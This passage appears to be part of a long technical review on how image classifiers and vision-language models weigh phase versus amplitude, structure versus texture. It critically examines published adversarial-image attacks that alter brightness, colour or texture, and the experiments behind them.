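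The models probably did not recognise the amplitude object at all. Four of them also captioned the images, and their captions never mentioned it. Gavrikov and colleagues gave the models solved examples in which the right answer was always the amplitude object, and asked them for the rule. The models described only the phase object and often wrote that the given answers were wrong.

This affects what the 99% means. A cue-conflict test shows a preference only if observers can recognise both cues. If nobody can recognise a clock from its amplitudes, observers will answer according to phase by default. The test is then good evidence that phase is the more informative cue for these observers, but weak evidence about which cue they would choose if they could recognise both.

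### What the models' internal values reveal

To test whether the models contained this information, Gavrikov and colleagues trained linear classifiers, or probes, on the internal values of every layer. Each probe had to name both objects in an image. For left against right, top against bottom and object against text, the best probes had an average accuracy of 96 to 99% over the two objects. For amplitude against phase, the best average was 62%.

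That is low, but it doesn't mean the amplitude object left no trace. Accuracy on one object can't exceed 100%, so an average of 62% requires at least 24% on the other, compared with about 6% from guessing. The probes had only 1,200 training images and between 0.8 and 7.7 million input values, so better probes might recover more. But they did very well on the left and right halves under the same limits.

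Gavrikov and colleagues also tried to change the models' answers without relying on prompts. They added 32 learned "steering tokens" to the image patches inside the vision encoder and trained them to make the model answer based on a chosen cue, while the rest of the model stayed frozen. With tokens trained for amplitude, InternVL3.5-8B gave 0.8% amplitude answers and Qwen3.5-9B gave 0.1%. This is stronger evidence than the failed prompts because the training didn't depend on the model understanding a description of amplitude. Either the encoders discard most of what amplitude could reveal about the class, or they keep it in a form that this method can't access.

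### Coarse structure against fine structure

The last column of the table comes from a different test, which puts coarse detail in conflict with fine detail. Gavrikov and colleagues combined all frequencies below 15% of the maximum from one photograph with the remaining frequencies from another. Each photograph contributed both the amplitudes and the phases of its frequencies.

Here the results differed by model family. Both Gemma models favoured high frequencies, all six InternVL models favoured low ones, and the Qwen models ranged from 49% to 59% low-frequency answers. People favoured low frequencies more strongly than any model did at its default settings.

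These preferences depend heavily on the set-up. With the cutoff at 5% instead of 15%, all four models in the table chose the high-frequency object at least 98.7% of the time. At 30%, they chose the low-frequency object more than 92% of the time. When Gemma-4-E4B used 70 tokens per image instead of 1,120, its low-frequency answers rose from 42% to 81%, presumably because each token covered a larger area and lost fine detail. People's preference may partly reflect their use of small phone screens, where fine detail is harder to see.

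On this conflict, steering tokens raised high-frequency answers from 40% to 99% in InternVL3.5-8B and from 44% to 87% in Qwen3.5-9B. So models that agree almost perfectly about phase can still differ in whether they follow an image's broad forms or its fine edges, and researchers can change which they follow.

### Earlier evidence that networks use amplitude

The near-total preference for phase in these models doesn't extend to all image classifiers. In *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) combined the phases of a revolver image with the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle image. A convolutional network classified the result as a jigsaw puzzle, although people could still see the revolver. The paper also reports similar cases among the 32-pixel-wide images of CIFAR-10. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens. The jigsaw puzzle may also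 resemble the corduroy case, since its repeating pieces could concentrate amplitude in a few waves.

Chen and colleagues also trained 18-layer ResNets on images rebuilt from different frequency bands of the amplitudes and phases. The networks did best when the amplitudes and phases came from the same band, which suggests that they used both. Restricting the amplitudes changed accuracy more than restricting the phases did, and Chen and colleagues concluded that ordinary networks rely more on amplitude.

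They proposed to correct this in training by giving each image the amplitudes of another image and keeping the label of the image that supplied the phases, so amplitude no longer predicts the class. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this lowered the average error of four architectures from 29.0% to 19.7%. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, it lowered the corruption error from 80.6 to 69.3, while the error on clean images rose slightly, from 23.9% to 24.4%.

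The improvement fits the idea that the networks had relied too much on amplitude, but doesn't prove that they had. Swapping amplitudes also gives the network far more varied images, and Mummadi and colleagues found that variety could explain the similar benefit of training on stylised images.

The "colour" images of Ge and colleagues, which kept the amplitudes but not the phases, are better evidence that amplitude is informative. Networks trained on these images did far better than people, though partly because of colour itself. A network can therefore learn to use amplitude even when people can't see the object.

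A more recent experiment found a much weaker effect of phase in image classifiers than in vision-language models. Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, swapped the phases of photographs and tested two small networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The networks chose the class of the image that supplied the phase only about 14% of the time. The other 86% of answers may have included unrelated classes as well as the class of the amplitude image, because an unfamiliar mixed image can confuse a network. The gap between this 14% and the vision-language models' 99% has several possible causes, since the networks were much smaller and had more classes to choose from.

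When Yıldırım also swapped "phase" between the networks' internal values for two images, about three quarters of the answers in both networks followed the image that supplied the phase. The figure reached 91% in a vision transformer and 88% in a ResNet-50. But in some of these tests, phase meant only whether an internal value was positive or negative. The results concern how networks store a class, and they don't show that the networks identified the class from the image's structure.

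### Why phase is not the same as structure

Moving a photograph of a cat 20 pixels to the right changes nearly all its phases but preserves its contours and the arrangement of its parts. The structure must therefore lie in how the phases relate to each other rather than in their individual values, as the row of pixels with the lost edges illustrates.

Those relations determine small details as well as large ones. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) observed that a picture made from phases alone often looks like the original with its fine detail emphasised and noise added. This is expected because setting all amplitudes equal strengthens the high frequencies, which are normally weak. After a phase swap, fragments of contours from the image that supplied the phase remain throughout the picture. A BagNet, which ignores how its small windows are arranged, could in principle recognise the object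 from those fragments and score highly for phase. The visual anagrams are a better test of arrangement because both pictures in a pair contain the same pieces.

Phase also matters for texture. Ricci and colleagues trained a small network to tell two textures, cotton and lace, apart in patches 16 pixels wide. Early in training, swapping the phases between the two classes made little difference to the network's performance, so it was using amplitude. Later the swap reduced its performance, because it had learned to use phase as well. In another version, they set every amplitude to 1, so only phase distinguished the two textures. The network still learned to tell them apart, although more slowly.

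Some textures depend on their phases more than others. According to *A survey of exemplar-based texture synthesis* (2017), randomising the phases works extremely well for fine, grainy patterns with no geometric structure, but fails for textures with larger structured elements. In an image of a brick wall, for example, the bricks would disappear. *Modelling local phase of images and textures with applications in phase denoising* (2018) similarly distinguishes textures that random phases barely change from those they alter severely.

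Amplitude alone is a poor stand-in for what people call texture. Ricci and colleagues explain that in image patches whose statistics are the same everywhere, amplitudes determine only how pairs of pixels vary together. The elephant skin in the cue-conflict images has sharp creases, which, like all edges, need waves that line up. A phase swap that keeps only the elephant's amplitudes loses those creases, and with them most of what makes the skin look like an elephant's.

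This may explain why the two kinds of test give such different results. In the earlier cue-conflict experiment, vision-language models choosing between shape and texture had a shape bias of 53 to 74%. If phase measured shape and amplitude measured texture, the phase swap should give similar figures, but the newer models followed phase at least 98.7% of the time. Some of the difference could come from two years of progress between the models. A simpler explanation for much of it is that the first experiment used recognisable textures, while the second used amplitudes that were not recognisable.

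## Adversarial images that keep structure and change brightness or colour

Changing only an image's brightness or colour leaves everything in the picture where it is, so it tests structure more gently than a phase swap, which scatters contour fragments from one photograph across another. Three papers from 2018 and 2019 used such changes to make adversarial images. In the 2018 experiments, these images reduced networks' accuracy from over 90% to around 10% or below.

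Peng and colleagues, and Hosseini and Poovendran, argue that their adversarial images keep the meaning of the originals because they have the same structure. The results are good evidence that preserving what these papers call structure isn't enough to preserve a network's answer. They provide almost no evidence about whether people rely on structure, because the argument assumes that they do.

### The small-perturbation limit

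Anyone who alters a picture of a cat to mislead a network needs people to go on calling it a cat, but can't know what people will call it before the picture exists. The usual solution is to change the picture so little that the label almost certainly survives. Peng and colleagues write this as two conditions on the altered image $x'$:

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x') \neq C_{\text{true}}(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_p \le \delta$$

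Here $C_{\text{true}}(x)$ is the label people give the original, $f_k$ is the network's score for class $k$, $\delta$ is the largest change allowed, and $p$ determines how to measure the size of a change. For $p=\infty$, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value, and for $p=2$, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If a row of pixels goes from 50, 50, 60, 60 to 53, 50, 60, 56, the size of the change is 4 for $p=\infty$ and 5 for $p=2$.

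With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, common limits for $p=\infty$ are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The MNIST limit can be much larger because the digits are nearly pure white on nearly pure black.

Peng and colleagues object that the limit is stricter than it needs to be. Darkening a whole photograph by 30 levels far exceeds a limit of 8, but the cat is still obviously a cat. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, put the difference formally:

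$$(x_1,\dots,x_n) \to (x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_n+\delta_n) \qquad\text{versus}\qquad (x_1,\dots,x_n) \to (f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

On the left, each pixel changes by its own amount $\delta_i$, so the changes must stay small to avoid filling the picture with noise. On the right, all pixels go through the same function $f$. This preserves relations between pixels, such as shape boundaries and shading, so Laidlaw and Feizi argue that larger changes can go unnoticed.

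### One brightness curve for all pixels

For their 2018 method, Peng and colleagues define a structure pattern as the set of all pixels in an image that share one grey level $c$:

$$\{(m,n) : x(m,n)=c\}$$

where $m$ and $n$ give the pixel's position. The method sends every pixel through one curve,

$$g(x) = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{11} w_i\,x^{\gamma_i} + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{11} w_i^2\Big), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

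where $x$ is the pixel's brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the exponents $\gamma_i$ have fixed values between 0.04 and 25. Peng and colleagues fitted the 11 weights $w_i$ to make a network's errors on the training images as large as possible. Each network therefore gets one curve, which applies to every image. The term with $\alpha$ is there to discourage drastic changes, and they set it to zero for MNIST.

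The curve doesn't depend on a pixel's position, so pixels that matched before still match afterwards. Pixels with different grey levels usually stay different, though the formula doesn't guarantee it.

On MNIST, nearly all pixels are close to 0 or 1, so the formula produces almost only two values. A black pixel is 0, and every power of 0 is 0, so it becomes sigmoid(0), or 0.5. A white pixel is 1, and every power of 1 is 1, so it becomes the sigmoid of the sum of the weights. If the weights add up to 2, the digit's pixels become 0.88, which gives a light digit on a grey background. If the weights add up to −2, the digit's pixels become 0.12, which is darker than the background. The attack in effect repaints all the digits in the same two shades. Peng and colleagues compare the results to one person's handwriting with different pens and papers.

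They tested the method on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The defended networks had been adversarially trained with small perturbations. The table shows their main network's accuracy under this method and, for comparison, under projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard small-perturbation attack.

| | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, defended | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | Fashion-MNIST, defended |
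|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.0% | 98.1% | 91.2% | 74.8% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 88.1% | 0.0% | 55.4% |
| Brightness curve | 9.7% | 13.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Small perturbations did more damage to the ordinary networks, while the brightness curve did far more to the defended ones. That makes sense because the defence covered changes of up to 0.3, and the curve changes MNIST's black background by 0.5.

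The attack also worked on other networks. Four other defended networks correctly classified only 6 to 9% of the digits altered to mislead the main network, compared with 90 to 94% of digits altered with PGD.

Peng and colleagues also tested the brightness curve on a defended MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had published as a public challenge. The network's accuracy was 88.79% under the best earlier attack and 9.79% under the brightness curve. Peng and colleagues call the comparison "a bit unfair" because the earlier attackers had to keep their perturbations small and they didn't. In a version of the challenge where attackers couldn't inspect the network, the figures were 92.76% and 9.80%.

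### The same answer for every digit

The main MNIST network labelled every altered digit "8". Its accuracy was 9.74% because 974 of the 10,000 test digits are eights. Of the other four ordinary networks, one labelled 99.99% of the digits "8", one labelled 99.93% "5", and one labelled 99.13% "2". The fourth labelled 89% "3" and 11% "8". On Fashion-MNIST, the main network labelled every image a bag.

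Something similar may have happened to the Madry network, since 980 of the test digits are zeros and a network that always predicted "0" would score exactly 9.80%.

So these networks stopped distinguishing between digits at all. Peng and colleagues conclude that networks "are not very good at learning shapes and structures", especially on images unlike the training data. They speculate that on such images networks rely mainly on the distribution of pixel values.

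Their qualification about unfamiliar images is essential. MNIST digits are white strokes on black, with no colour or texture such as fur. A network that classifies 99% of them correctly must be using the form or position of the strokes, because there is little else to use. The network has therefore learned to use these features, and the attack shows that this ability can disappear when the greys change.

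The constant answers fit the speculation about pixel values, since all the altered digits contain nearly the same two greys. They fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that inputs far outside the usual range push the network's internal values to extremes, so it picks the same class whatever the picture shows.

### Shifting groups of pixels by equal amounts

The 2018 method did not limit the size of the change, and Peng and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the results could look unnatural. Their new method restored a limit, but a looser one, and defined structure patterns more broadly. It divides the image's positions and colour channels into regions, and the range of pixel values in each region into intervals. A structure pattern is the set of pixels in region $s$ whose values fall in interval $v$.

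All pixels in a pattern shift by the same amount $\eta(s,v)$:

$$x' = x + \sum_{s,v}\eta(s,v)\,b_{s,v}, \qquad |\eta(s,v)| \le \delta$$

where $b_{s,v}$ is a mask with 1 for pixels in the pattern and 0 for all others. Unlike the 2018 curve, the shifts are different for each image.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 3,072 pixel values. An ordinary small-perturbation attack can change each value separately. Peng and colleagues treated each channel as a region and divided it into 255 intervals, which left only 3 × 255 = 765 adjustable shifts. To compensate, they raised the limit on changes from 8 brightness levels to 20.

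The reduction is smaller than the word "structure" suggests, because on average about four pixel values share each shift. A rare value may belong to a single pixel, which can then change independently of the others.

A row of four pixels illustrates what the method keeps. If their values are 50, 50, 60 and 60, the row has a faint edge in the middle and is brighter on the right.

| Shift of the 50s | Shift of the 60s | Result | Right side minus left side |
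|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 50, 50, 60, 60 | +10 |
| +20 | −10 | 70, 70, 50, 50 | −20 |
| +5 | −5 | 55, 55, 55, 55 | 0 |

If the two left pixels shift by +20 and the two right pixels by −10, the pixels within each group still match. But the contrast reverses, so the left side is now brighter. Shifts of +5 and −5 remove the edge, even though the pixels in each group move together as the method requires.

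If each pixel value can shift by at most 20 levels, the difference between two pixels in a channel can change by up to 40. Edges stronger than 40 levels always keep their direction, while weaker ones can vanish or reverse. The method can also create edges. Shifts that alternate between +20 and −20 turn a smooth gradient of 50, 51, 52, 53 into stripes of 70, 31, 72, 33.

Laidlaw and Feizi added a rule against this. If two colours are closer than some distance $r$, the function must move them by nearly the same amount:

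$$\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert \le r \;\Rightarrow\; \big\lVert (f(x_i)-x_i)-(f(x_j)-x_j)\big\rVert \le \epsilon_{\text{smooth}}$$

In practice they encouraged this with a penalty rather than strictly enforcing it. Their attack still reduced a 32-layer ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 3.0%. So networks can also fail under fairly smooth recolouring, and artificial stripes probably don't fully explain the failures in the 2019 experiments.

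### How well the 2019 images transferred

Peng and colleagues define transferability more narrowly than usual. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy, under attack, of the network used to make the images, and $A_1,\dots,A_n$ the accuracy of $n$ other networks on the same images. Then

$$\text{transferability} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|A_0-A_j|}$$

On CIFAR-10, the structure-preserving images scored 28.5% higher than PGD's images and 386.75% higher than those from an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which fits its changes closely to one network. This means their average accuracy gap between networks was about 78% of PGD's and 21% of Carlini and Wagner's.

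This measure depends on how similar the networks' accuracies are, so an attack can score well without working. Suppose one attack leaves the first network 5% accurate and the others 15% accurate, while another leaves them 60% and 62% accurate. The gaps are 10 and 2 points, so the second attack scores five times higher despite being much weaker. Peng and colleagues recognise that misleading an unseen network requires low accuracy as well as high transferability, and they report that accuracy on their images was low in most tests. But the transferability percentages alone don't show how many images misled the other networks.

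On MNIST, Peng and colleagues allowed shifts of up to 0.4. At that limit, their images transferred to one defended network no better than images from other attacks. At a limit of 0.5, accuracy in the transfer test fell to 54%, and they report that people could still recognise the digits very well.

That may be true of the digits they made, but the definition doesn't ensure it. With a limit of 0.5, black pixels can rise to 0.5, white pixels can fall to 0.5, and every grey can move there too, leaving a blank image that still satisfies the rule about equal shifts.

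In tests where the attacker had full access to the network, the strongest attack was usually the 2019 method followed by Carlini and Wagner's. Carlini and Wagner's method changes pixels individually, so the resulting images no longer keep structure patterns as Peng and colleagues define them.

### Rotating the colours

*Semantic Adversarial Examples* takes a simpler approach, which *Natural Color Fool* (2022) credits as the first of the colour-based attacks. Hosseini and Poovendran describe each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value, which is the largest of its red, green and blue numbers. They add the same amount $\delta_H$ to every pixel's hue and the same amount $\delta_S$ to every pixel's saturation, and leave the value alone:

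$$x_H^* = (x_H+\delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x_S^* = \text{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1), \qquad x_V^* = x_V$$

The "mod 1" wraps the hue around the colour wheel, and "clip" keeps the saturation between 0 and 1. Only two numbers can be adjusted for each image, the shift in hue and the shift in saturation. Hosseini and Poovendran tried up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts per image, starting with small changes in saturation and stopping when the network gave a wrong answer.

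| Network, tested on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary images | Colour-shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Madry and colleagues' defended network | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16, also trained on colour-shifted images | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The 5.7% is a worst-case figure, because an image counts as correctly classified only if the network got it right under every shift the search tried. A single random change of hue misled VGG16 on just over 14% of the images, which is closer to the modest damage that rotating the hues did in *The Shape of Events*. The network may therefore handle most new colours well and still fail on at least one recoloured version of almost every image.

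Hosseini and Poovendran treat value as the part of the image that holds the object's structure, but value isn't the same as how bright a colour looks. Pure yellow (255, 255, 0) and pure blue (0, 0, 255) both have the maximum value, yet a standard greyscale conversion turns them into 226 and 29. If a yellow bird is in front of a wall with a grey level of 128, rotating the hue by half a turn makes the bird blue and leaves the wall grey. The bird goes from much lighter than the wall to much darker, so its outline stays in the same place but the contrast reverses, as in the row of four pixels.

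Changing brightness alone can also mislead a network. When Laidlaw and Feizi converted all images to greyscale before classification, their attack still lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 4.1%.

Later attacks changed colour more carefully. *ColorFool* (2019) restricts some regions to natural colour ranges and leaves the colours of people unchanged because observers are sensitive to them, so colour matters to people in at least some parts of a picture. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), which also changes texture, found that larger colour changes transferred better but looked slightly less realistic.

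### From kept structure to kept meaning

The case for calling these images adversarial has five steps:

1. People recognise an object mainly by its structure.
2. The altered image keeps the structure of the original.
3. People therefore still give it the original label.
4. The network gives it a different label.
5. The network is therefore wrong.

Step 4 is well supported, and step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4 if the human label is correct. Step 3 is harder to establish.

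For step 1, both groups rely on the idea that people favour shape, citing the 1988 study by Landau, Smith and Jones. Step 2 depends on what "structure" means. Peng and colleagues describe a structure as a continuous region that forms an object or the background. Their general definition could approximate this by using small regions, but the version they tested has no regions smaller than a whole colour channel. In an image of a grey elephant beside a grey wall, elephant and wall pixels with equal red values shift together, while two neighbouring pixels on the elephant's ear shift separately if their red values differ by one.

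The 2019 method in effect applies three brightness curves, one per channel, and it groups pixels without regard to their position. The pixels don't move, so most of the layout survives, but the same is true of any change that depends only on pixel values.

This kind of change to brightness or colour also preserves texture patterns. The dark and light hairs in a cat's fur stay where they were, and equal shades stay equal. Someone could therefore use the same method to argue that texture, rather than structure, carries an image's meaning. The experiment can't show whether structure or texture keeps the image recognisable to people, or which of them a network fails to use.

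Structure patterns can also survive changes that make a picture much harder to recognise. A photographic negative keeps all of them, because it replaces each grey level with exactly one other. Hosseini and Poovendran note that people find negatives harder to recognise than colour-shifted images, citing a study of faces. A more extreme change, swapping the 256 grey levels at random, would also keep every pattern but would turn a smoothly shaded face into speckles.

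The argument therefore works only if "structure" means two different things. If it means that equal pixels stay equal, step 2 is true, but there is no good reason to believe step 1. If it means the contours and parts that people see, step 1 is plausible, but keeping equal pixels equal is not enough to establish step 2.

### Asking people

The simplest way to support step 3 is to show people the altered images and ask what they see. Peng and colleagues don't report doing this in either of their papers, and neither do Hosseini and Poovendran. They rely on example images and their own judgment that the objects are recognisable.

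Other researchers had already tested whether people could still classify altered images. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 people classified altered MNIST digits about as well as the originals when pixel intensity changed by up to 0.7. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), three people labelled each of 4,800 altered pictures, mostly of scenes, and the majority vote matched the original class 99.2% of the time.

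Peng and colleagues would probably have got good results from a test like this on MNIST, since a grey seven on a grey background is still a seven if there is enough contrast. The outcome is less certain for classes that colour helps distinguish, such as kinds of fruit, but CIFAR-10's classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks, aren't of that sort. Without human labels the evidence is incomplete, but that isn't a reason to think the images' correct labels changed.

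*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that small perturbations can mislead people who see an image only briefly, though generally not people with unlimited time. The label in a human test can therefore depend on how long participants look at the image.

An image can also have more than one valid label. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) found that people agreed with the network's new label for 22% of the adversarial ImageNet photographs they were shown, often because the photograph did contain what the network named. This is much less of a problem for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where each image shows one digit or object.

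Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, separate three conditions for an adversarial image that earlier papers tended to combine: people must give it the same label as the original, the network must misclassify it, and it must look unaltered. They tested the last condition for six attacks, including Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shifts. Seventy-four people rated ImageNet photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Real photographs averaged 0.92 and colour-shifted ones −1.06.

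This is strong evidence against the claim that colour-shifted images look natural, but it doesn't undermine the claim about labels. Someone who sees a purple frog can be certain both that the picture has been edited and that it shows a frog. Peng and colleagues often use "natural" both for images that look unedited and for images whose subject is still recognisable, which makes their claims about people hard to test.

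Fazlija and colleagues also found that the colour shifts misled a defended ResNet-50 on only 14.2% of images, far below the success rate against Madry and colleagues' network on CIFAR-10. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Fazlija and colleagues chose photographs that the ResNet-50 classified correctly with high confidence, and ImageNet photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10's. Still, the colour shifts don't mislead every network on every dataset as often as they did on CIFAR-10.

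### What a successful attack counts against

If structure, as these papers use the term, determined a network's answer, no alteration that kept the structure would change the answer. Each successful attack is therefore evidence against the claim that this kind of structure fixes an image's meaning for networks.

Peng and colleagues say that meaning comes mainly from spatial structure. Their images are adversarial only if this is true of people and false of networks. They assume it for people and test it only on networks, where the results count against it.

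These results do not show that the networks rely on texture. The alterations keep texture patterns in the same sense that they keep contours, so if texture meant only which pixels match, a network that used only texture should also have resisted them. The alterations change colour, absolute brightness and the size and direction of contrasts, and the networks are evidently sensitive to at least some of these. For example, a filter that responds to a bright stroke on a dark background may not respond to a dark stroke of the same shape on a bright background.

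### Unfamiliar images

Peng and colleagues attribute their results to a difference between the test images and the training data. Ordinary training assumes that both come from the same distribution, and a network has no particular reason to work well on other images. People, who have seen writing in many colours, easily recognise a grey digit on a grey background, but the network had seen only white digits on black.

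This explains the 2018 results on MNIST well. One curve per network was enough, the networks gave nearly constant answers, and the same altered digits misled networks with different designs that had all trained on MNIST. The 2019 experiments also give this explanation some support. Peng and colleagues varied the size of the shifts and the number of intervals, and found that larger shifts consistently did more damage to the attacked network, while extra intervals added little beyond a certain point.

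Training on altered images also helps, as the explanation predicts. It raised VGG16's accuracy on colour-shifted images from 5.7% to 69.1%, and it raised the accuracy of Laidlaw and Feizi's network under their attack from 3.0% to 45.8%. New colours in the training set shouldn't have helped this much if the networks had been unable to use structure.

Unfamiliarity explains only part of the damage. A random hue shift can produce something as unfamiliar as a purple frog, but one such shift misled VGG16 on only about one image in seven. The rest of the damage came from searching for a shift that worked on each image. Laidlaw and Feizi limited their colour changes so that the altered images stayed close to the originals, and accuracy fell even further. Weaknesses near individual images, of the kind that ordinary small perturbations exploit, explain that result better than unfamiliarity does.

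Training on structure-preserving images also helped against images made for a different network, but it helped little when the attacker had full access to the network. This suggests that the network's lack of exposure to such images wasn't the only problem.

Giving the 765 groups random shifts as large as those the attack found could separate the two explanations. If accuracy fell almost as far, unfamiliar brightness would be the main cause. If it barely fell, the failures would depend on shifts chosen to exploit a particular network's weaknesses. Either result would be better evidence of how networks respond to brightness and contrast than of whether they rely more on structure than on texture, because both sets of images would keep the same contours and texture patterns in place.

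## Adversarial images that change texture, and attacks that rely on layout

Attacks that try to keep an image's meaning can also mislead a network by methods other than brightness curves and colour shifts. Some add the texture of another class without changing the layout, one treats the positions of image blocks as the structure, and the newest use an image generator to preserve the content.

These attacks mislead networks very reliably, but they add little evidence that structure carries meaning. Researchers mostly used similarity scores to check whether an image's meaning had survived, and those scores sometimes differ greatly from human judgments.

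### Adding another class's texture

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad and colleagues change a photograph so that a network gives a particular wrong answer. To make a lighthouse come out as a nautilus, for example, they find a nautilus picture whose internal values in a network are close to those of the lighthouse photograph. They then adjust the lighthouse's pixels to make this sum small:

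$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{texture}} + \beta\,L_{\text{answer}}$$

$L_{\text{texture}}$ compares the Gram matrices of the two pictures, and $L_{\text{answer}}$ is small when the network is confident in "nautilus". Unlike style transfer, this method has no term that keeps the objects where they are. The lighthouse remains in the image only because the adjustment starts from its photograph and stops after a few steps.

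The method made ResNet-50 give the attacker's chosen answer on 98.0% of images, and VGG-19 on 99.5%. Images made for one network misled another 20 to 35% of the time, compared with 5 to 17% for three earlier attacks. Bhattad and colleagues take this as a sign that texture is crucial to image classifiers.

That conclusion calls for caution, because they also describe the changes as imperceptible. People can see the elephant skin on the cat in the cue-conflict images, but they can't see the nautilus shell on the lighthouse here, so the network may be responding to a small perturbation that happens to have a textured pattern. The second term in the sum also pushes directly towards the wrong answer, whatever the texture.

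Setting $\beta$ to zero removes that push. At the lowest texture weight, ResNet-50 then gave the chosen answer on 25% of images, down from at least 96% with the push. This is still far above chance for 1,000 classes, so matching texture statistics has an effect of its own.

At higher texture weights, the reported success without the push ($\beta = 0$) is 96 to 99.6%, but these figures are doubtful. When $\beta$ is zero, $\alpha$ multiplies the whole sum, so raising it doesn't change which image minimizes the sum, though it might change how far the optimization gets in a few steps. All three figures also match those for a small non-zero $\beta$ to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

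If the attack worked by giving networks a texture cue, networks that rely less on texture should resist it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report relevant figures in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, where they made texture-altered images for a vision transformer and tested them on other networks. (This is a different group from the Jiang and colleagues who tried to match the damage to shape and texture.)

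| Network | Errors on unaltered images | Errors on texture-altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 25.8% |
| ResNet trained with stylised images | 6.7% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50 trained to reduce both shape and texture bias | 4.1% | 16.4% |

Training with stylised images made no difference. However, a network trained only on stylised images classifies about 60% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, and the one tested here managed 93% on the unaltered images. It is probably the version that was also trained on ordinary photographs, and its bias towards shape may be much weaker. The third network was somewhat more resistant, with a rise of 12 points instead of 19, so the evidence is mixed.

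### Recolouring with the lightness fixed

The second method of Bhattad and colleagues uses a network that colours black-and-white photographs. This network accepts hints, which are small samples of the colour a spot should have. The attack varies the hints until the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker chose.

The method keeps the lightness of the original image, so a yellow bird that is lighter than the grey wall behind it can't become darker than the wall, as it can when Hosseini and Poovendran rotate the hues. The method is also designed to preserve colours that are easy to predict, such as the grey of a road, and to change colours that vary widely, such as an umbrella's.

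This recolouring is a more careful way to keep a picture recognisable than random hue and saturation shifts. It made ResNet-50 give the chosen answer on 99.8% of images, compared with 1.2% for the random shifts. However, neither method can separate structure from texture.

A less restrained version of the attack altered the colouring network itself and produced unrealistic colours. Pictures altered to be classified as "golf cart" turned green, like a golf course. When the target was the tench, a fish, a grey road turned blue, though the car on it remained plainly visible. Bhattad and colleagues suggest that the classifier treated the blue as sea. This is a guess, and tench live in fresh water, but the green golf carts fit the earlier evidence that misleading colour does more harm than missing colour.

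They also suggest a simpler explanation for the recolouring attack in general. In natural photographs, colour usually changes at edges, where lightness changes too. Patches that differ in colour but not in lightness may have been absent from the classifiers' training data.

### What people noticed

To test how realistic the altered pictures looked, Bhattad and colleagues showed 598 people pairs of pictures, one altered and one not, for three seconds and asked them to pick the realistic one. If people couldn't tell the difference, they would choose the altered picture half the time.

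| Attack | Average largest change to a pixel value (scale 0 to 1) | Altered picture chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary small perturbation | 0.05 | 49.7% |
| The same attack, enlarged | 0.21 | 35.5% |
| The same attack, enlarged further | 0.35 | 33.2% |
| Texture transfer | 0.20 | 43.3% |
| Recolouring | 0.45 | 47.3% |

Recolouring images changed their pixels about twice as much as the first enlarged perturbation did, yet people found the recolouring much harder to spot. This is good evidence that the size of the largest pixel change is a poor guide to what people notice.

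The figures near 50% are less impressive than they look, because people may have been choosing partly by subject, which would pull the scores for all attacks towards 50%. Even with the ordinary small perturbation, people chose the altered picture 75% of the time for one class (the merganser, a duck) and 27% for another (the photocopier). That gap would be strange if each pair showed the same photograph with and without the changes. The study also drew 600 pairs from 200 altered images, so many pairs probably showed two different subjects.

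The participants also judged realism and didn't name the object, and realism doesn't determine whether a picture keeps its label. The purple frog looked edited but kept its label, and a picture could also lose its label while still looking natural.

### Keeping the blocks in place

Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability*, use structure differently, only to compute a perturbation. They add this perturbation to the original image, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels, so the image's label is hardly in doubt.

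A perturbation fitted closely to one network often fails on others. To find one that works more generally, Wang and colleagues make many altered copies of the photograph, which the viewer never sees, and look for a perturbation that raises the network's average error across them. They cut each copy into a grid and alter every block separately, for example by flipping one block, turning the next upside down, dimming a third and adding noise to a fourth.

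The method relies on networks still recognising the copies, because otherwise errors on the copies would be a poor guide to errors on the original. Peng and colleagues assumed roughly the opposite about their own images, which were meant to keep their structure for people but make networks fail.

Wang and colleagues define structure as the relative positions of the blocks' centres, and use this definition to explain why the copies should stay recognisable. They give the example of a dog, whose body should be between its head and tail, and whose legs should be below its body.

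The example is sensible, but the definition doesn't capture it. The centres depend only on where the cuts fall, not on what the blocks contain. Painting every block plain grey would keep this structure, and a dog and a teapot cut along the same lines would have the same structure. The definition also needs to require that each block still shows its part of the dog.

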